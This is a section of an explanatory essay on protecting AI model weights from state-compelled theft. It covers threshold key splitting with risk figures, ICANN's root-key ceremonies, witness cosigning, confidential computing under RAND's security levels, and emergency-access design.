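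### How much independence reduces the risk

Nobody knows how likely a state is to compel a particular engineer, so the probabilities here start from an invented figure. Assume that each of five holders has a 5 percent chance of compulsion in a given year and that each case is independent of the others. The chance that officials compel at least three is the sum of the chances for exactly three, four and five:

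10·(0.05)³·(0.95)² + 5·(0.05)⁴·(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.0012

This chance is about 0.12 percent a year, or roughly once in 860 years. But if three of the holders live in one state, and that state compels them together, the chance is 5 percent a year. Splitting the key then protects the developer from theft no better than giving all of it to one person.

| Arrangement, with the same invented 5 percent | Yearly chance that officials have enough shares to use the key |
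|---|---|
| One person holds the whole key | 5% |
| Three of five holders in one state, which compels them together | 5% |
| Two holders in each of two states and one in a third; each state compels all its holders together | 0.7% |
| Five holders, all independent | 0.12% |

The third arrangement follows the placement rule and is possible with offices in three countries. No state can use the key alone, so two would have to act in the same year and combine what they obtained. The calculation assumes their decisions are independent, which may be too optimistic for close allies. If the United States and the United Kingdom worked together on a case, a developer with two holders in each country would in effect have four holders in one state.

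In another respect, the figures are too pessimistic because they count three cases of compulsion at any time in a year, although the holders could replace their shares every month.

### The people who guard the internet's root key

Since 2010, internet engineers have spread access to the root key of the Domain Name System among people from many countries. The system turns names such as example.com into network addresses. A security extension adds signatures that let computers check the addresses they receive, and all of these signatures depend on the root key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the naming system, keeps the key in HSMs at two facilities, in Virginia and California.

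ICANN does not let its own staff use the root key alone. In ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021), a speaker described 21 outside representatives. Fourteen are cryptographic officers, in two sets of seven, who attend formal signing ceremonies at the facilities about four times a year. Each officer has the key to a safe-deposit box containing smart cards that activate the HSM, according to *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* from IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root. The other seven representatives hold smart cards that can decrypt a backup of the root key after a catastrophe.

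A ceremony needs three officers, and more than three are invited in case flights are delayed, according to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*. When three of seven officers are needed, the placement rule allows two per state. ICANN's officers are spread more widely than that according to the current list in IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, where no country appears twice within either set of officers. One set comes from Australia, Sweden, the Czech Republic, the United States, Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka. Two of the seven backup holders are from the United States, which the rule allows for any threshold from three to five. Another backup holder is from China, and if the Chinese government ordered that person to hand over their card, it would have one of the seven.

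ICANN's arrangement is much weaker against the United States. Both facilities and the boxes with the officers' smart cards are there. The officers also have to travel there for every ceremony, when American authorities could reach the machines, the cards and enough officers to use them. A developer could avoid this by letting holders sign from their own countries.

APNIC explains that the outsiders at ICANN's ceremonies are there as witnesses, so that the public can trust the signatures. ICANN did not design the ceremonies mainly to resist governments. The United States could probably take control of the root key by force, but doing so secretly would be very hard. A developer would need more than this to protect its weights, because publicity would not recover a stolen copy.

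### Witnesses who make secret changes visible

A state could also compel an engineer to install a modified program on the servers that store and run the weights. The program could then send the weights elsewhere without any key holder's approval. Syta and colleagues propose a defense called witness cosigning, in which computers accept an update only if its publisher and enough independent witnesses have signed it.

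The paper warns that governments might coerce software companies into signing compromised updates for particular users. A state with the publisher's signing key would still have to either obtain the keys of many witnesses in many countries or show its update to honest witnesses and risk discovery.

Witnesses can check that only one official program exists for each version number, even if they can't tell whether a program is malicious. If officials wanted a special version for the server that holds the weights, they would have to show the witnesses two programs with the same number or send the modified one to everybody. Either would attract attention. The witnesses could be engineers in the developer's other offices or, better, people outside the company. They could compare digital fingerprints of the programs without seeing the confidential code.

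It is technically feasible to use large numbers of witnesses. In the researchers' tests, 8,192 witnesses signed a statement together in slightly over two seconds on average, with simulated delays as long as those between distant countries. Adding the system to an existing program that keeps public logs took about 315 lines of code and less than a week of one person's work. The tests did not cover how people would behave, such as whether witnesses would pay attention or give in to a threat. The method deters only a state that wants to stay hidden.

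Witness cosigning makes compulsion easier to investigate than threshold signing does, because cosigned statements record which witnesses were missing, while a threshold signature often doesn't show which key holders took part. A developer that uses threshold signing should keep its own log of who signed each instruction, or it may not know whom to ask when something goes wrong.

### When the state orders the company

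Splitting a key among employees defends against states that can reach only some of them. If the US government orders an American developer to release its weights, head office can tell all five holders to sign. The holders in Zurich and Tokyo would see a normal instruction from their employer. If one of them refused, the company could appoint somebody else.

RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes access that a company's leaders knowingly approve, often in secret. At SL4, RAND recommends telling employees how to report suspicious access to someone outside the company, such as the FBI, if a senior executive is involved. This would help if the executive were working for a foreign state, but would do little if the US government had ordered the access.

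Outside holders would be harder to direct. IANA bars anyone directly affiliated with ICANN or the companies that help it run the root from becoming a representative. A developer could likewise give some shares to law firms or foundations abroad, with contracts that let them refuse an instruction they believe to be forced. But few developers would want an outside organization to be able to stop them from using their own product. The contracts also wouldn't bind a government, which could order the company to copy the weights from the machines that run the model.

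The June 2026 order to Anthropic went to the company and did not depend on any key holder. A split key therefore helps an American developer most against British, Indian or Chinese pressure on its staff, but does little against the US government.

### What happens to the weights while the model runs

To run a model, a computer normally decrypts the weights and keeps them in memory. An administrator who controls that computer, or anyone who can change its software, may be able to copy the weights from memory even if the company has split the key to the stored file. Popular models run on many machines, and most of those machines have to work all day without waiting for several people to approve access.

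Confidential computing closes part of this gap. It uses special hardware to create a protected area, which the machine's own administrators can't look into, and decrypts the weights only there. RAND reported overwhelming agreement among its experts that this would be a major improvement, and set three conditions for it:

- The hardware must resist physical attack as well as software attacks.
- The key to the weights must originate inside the protected area and never leave it.
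- The area must run only approved, signed programs, which may output the model's answers but not the weights or the key.

In mid-2024, protected areas on the chips that run AI models did not meet the first condition, and RAND did not consider the technology ready for commercial use. Chip makers have had more than two years to improve it. But even perfect hardware would run any program with the right signature, so a state could compel the people who sign the programs. The developer would need threshold signing or foreign witnesses for program signing too. It would also have to trust the chip maker, which has its own staff and home state.

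For SL5, RAND suggests specialized devices similar to HSMs that would store the weights themselves. These devices could run and adjust a model but would have no function for exporting it, so even all the key holders together could not extract the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and said many practical questions remained open, including how a company would copy a model to thousands of them.

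Anthropic has been testing a less extreme approach. Its roadmap says it built a prototype of its main workflows under "extreme security practices" to find out how much they would reduce productivity. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two, but by October it planned to run models in isolated environments soon. It had put less work into the physical security to match, which would matter most against a state that can enter the building.

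None of these measures stops officials from using the model through a compelled engineer's login.

### Emergencies

Rules that require several people's approval are most inconvenient when something breaks. If a server fails at 3 a.m. in San Francisco and four of the five key holders are asleep, traveling or unreachable, nobody can open the weights. RAND accepts this at SL5, where staff may not break a security rule even if the whole system is down. A company with paying customers is unlikely to accept that, especially if a rival's service is still running.

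Many companies keep an emergency account that bypasses the normal approvals. It is the obvious target for officials, because an engineer with access to it can act without a colleague's approval and claim to be handling an emergency.

A developer can avoid most of this conflict by treating stopping and copying differently. One person should be able to cancel a login, disconnect a server or shut down a model at any hour without approval. Copying the weights should always require approval from several people in different countries, and it is rarely too urgent to wait until staff in Tokyo or Zurich are awake.

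A state could also misuse the power to stop things, by making an engineer in London switch off a model. Customers would notice within minutes, and the company could switch the model back on from California.
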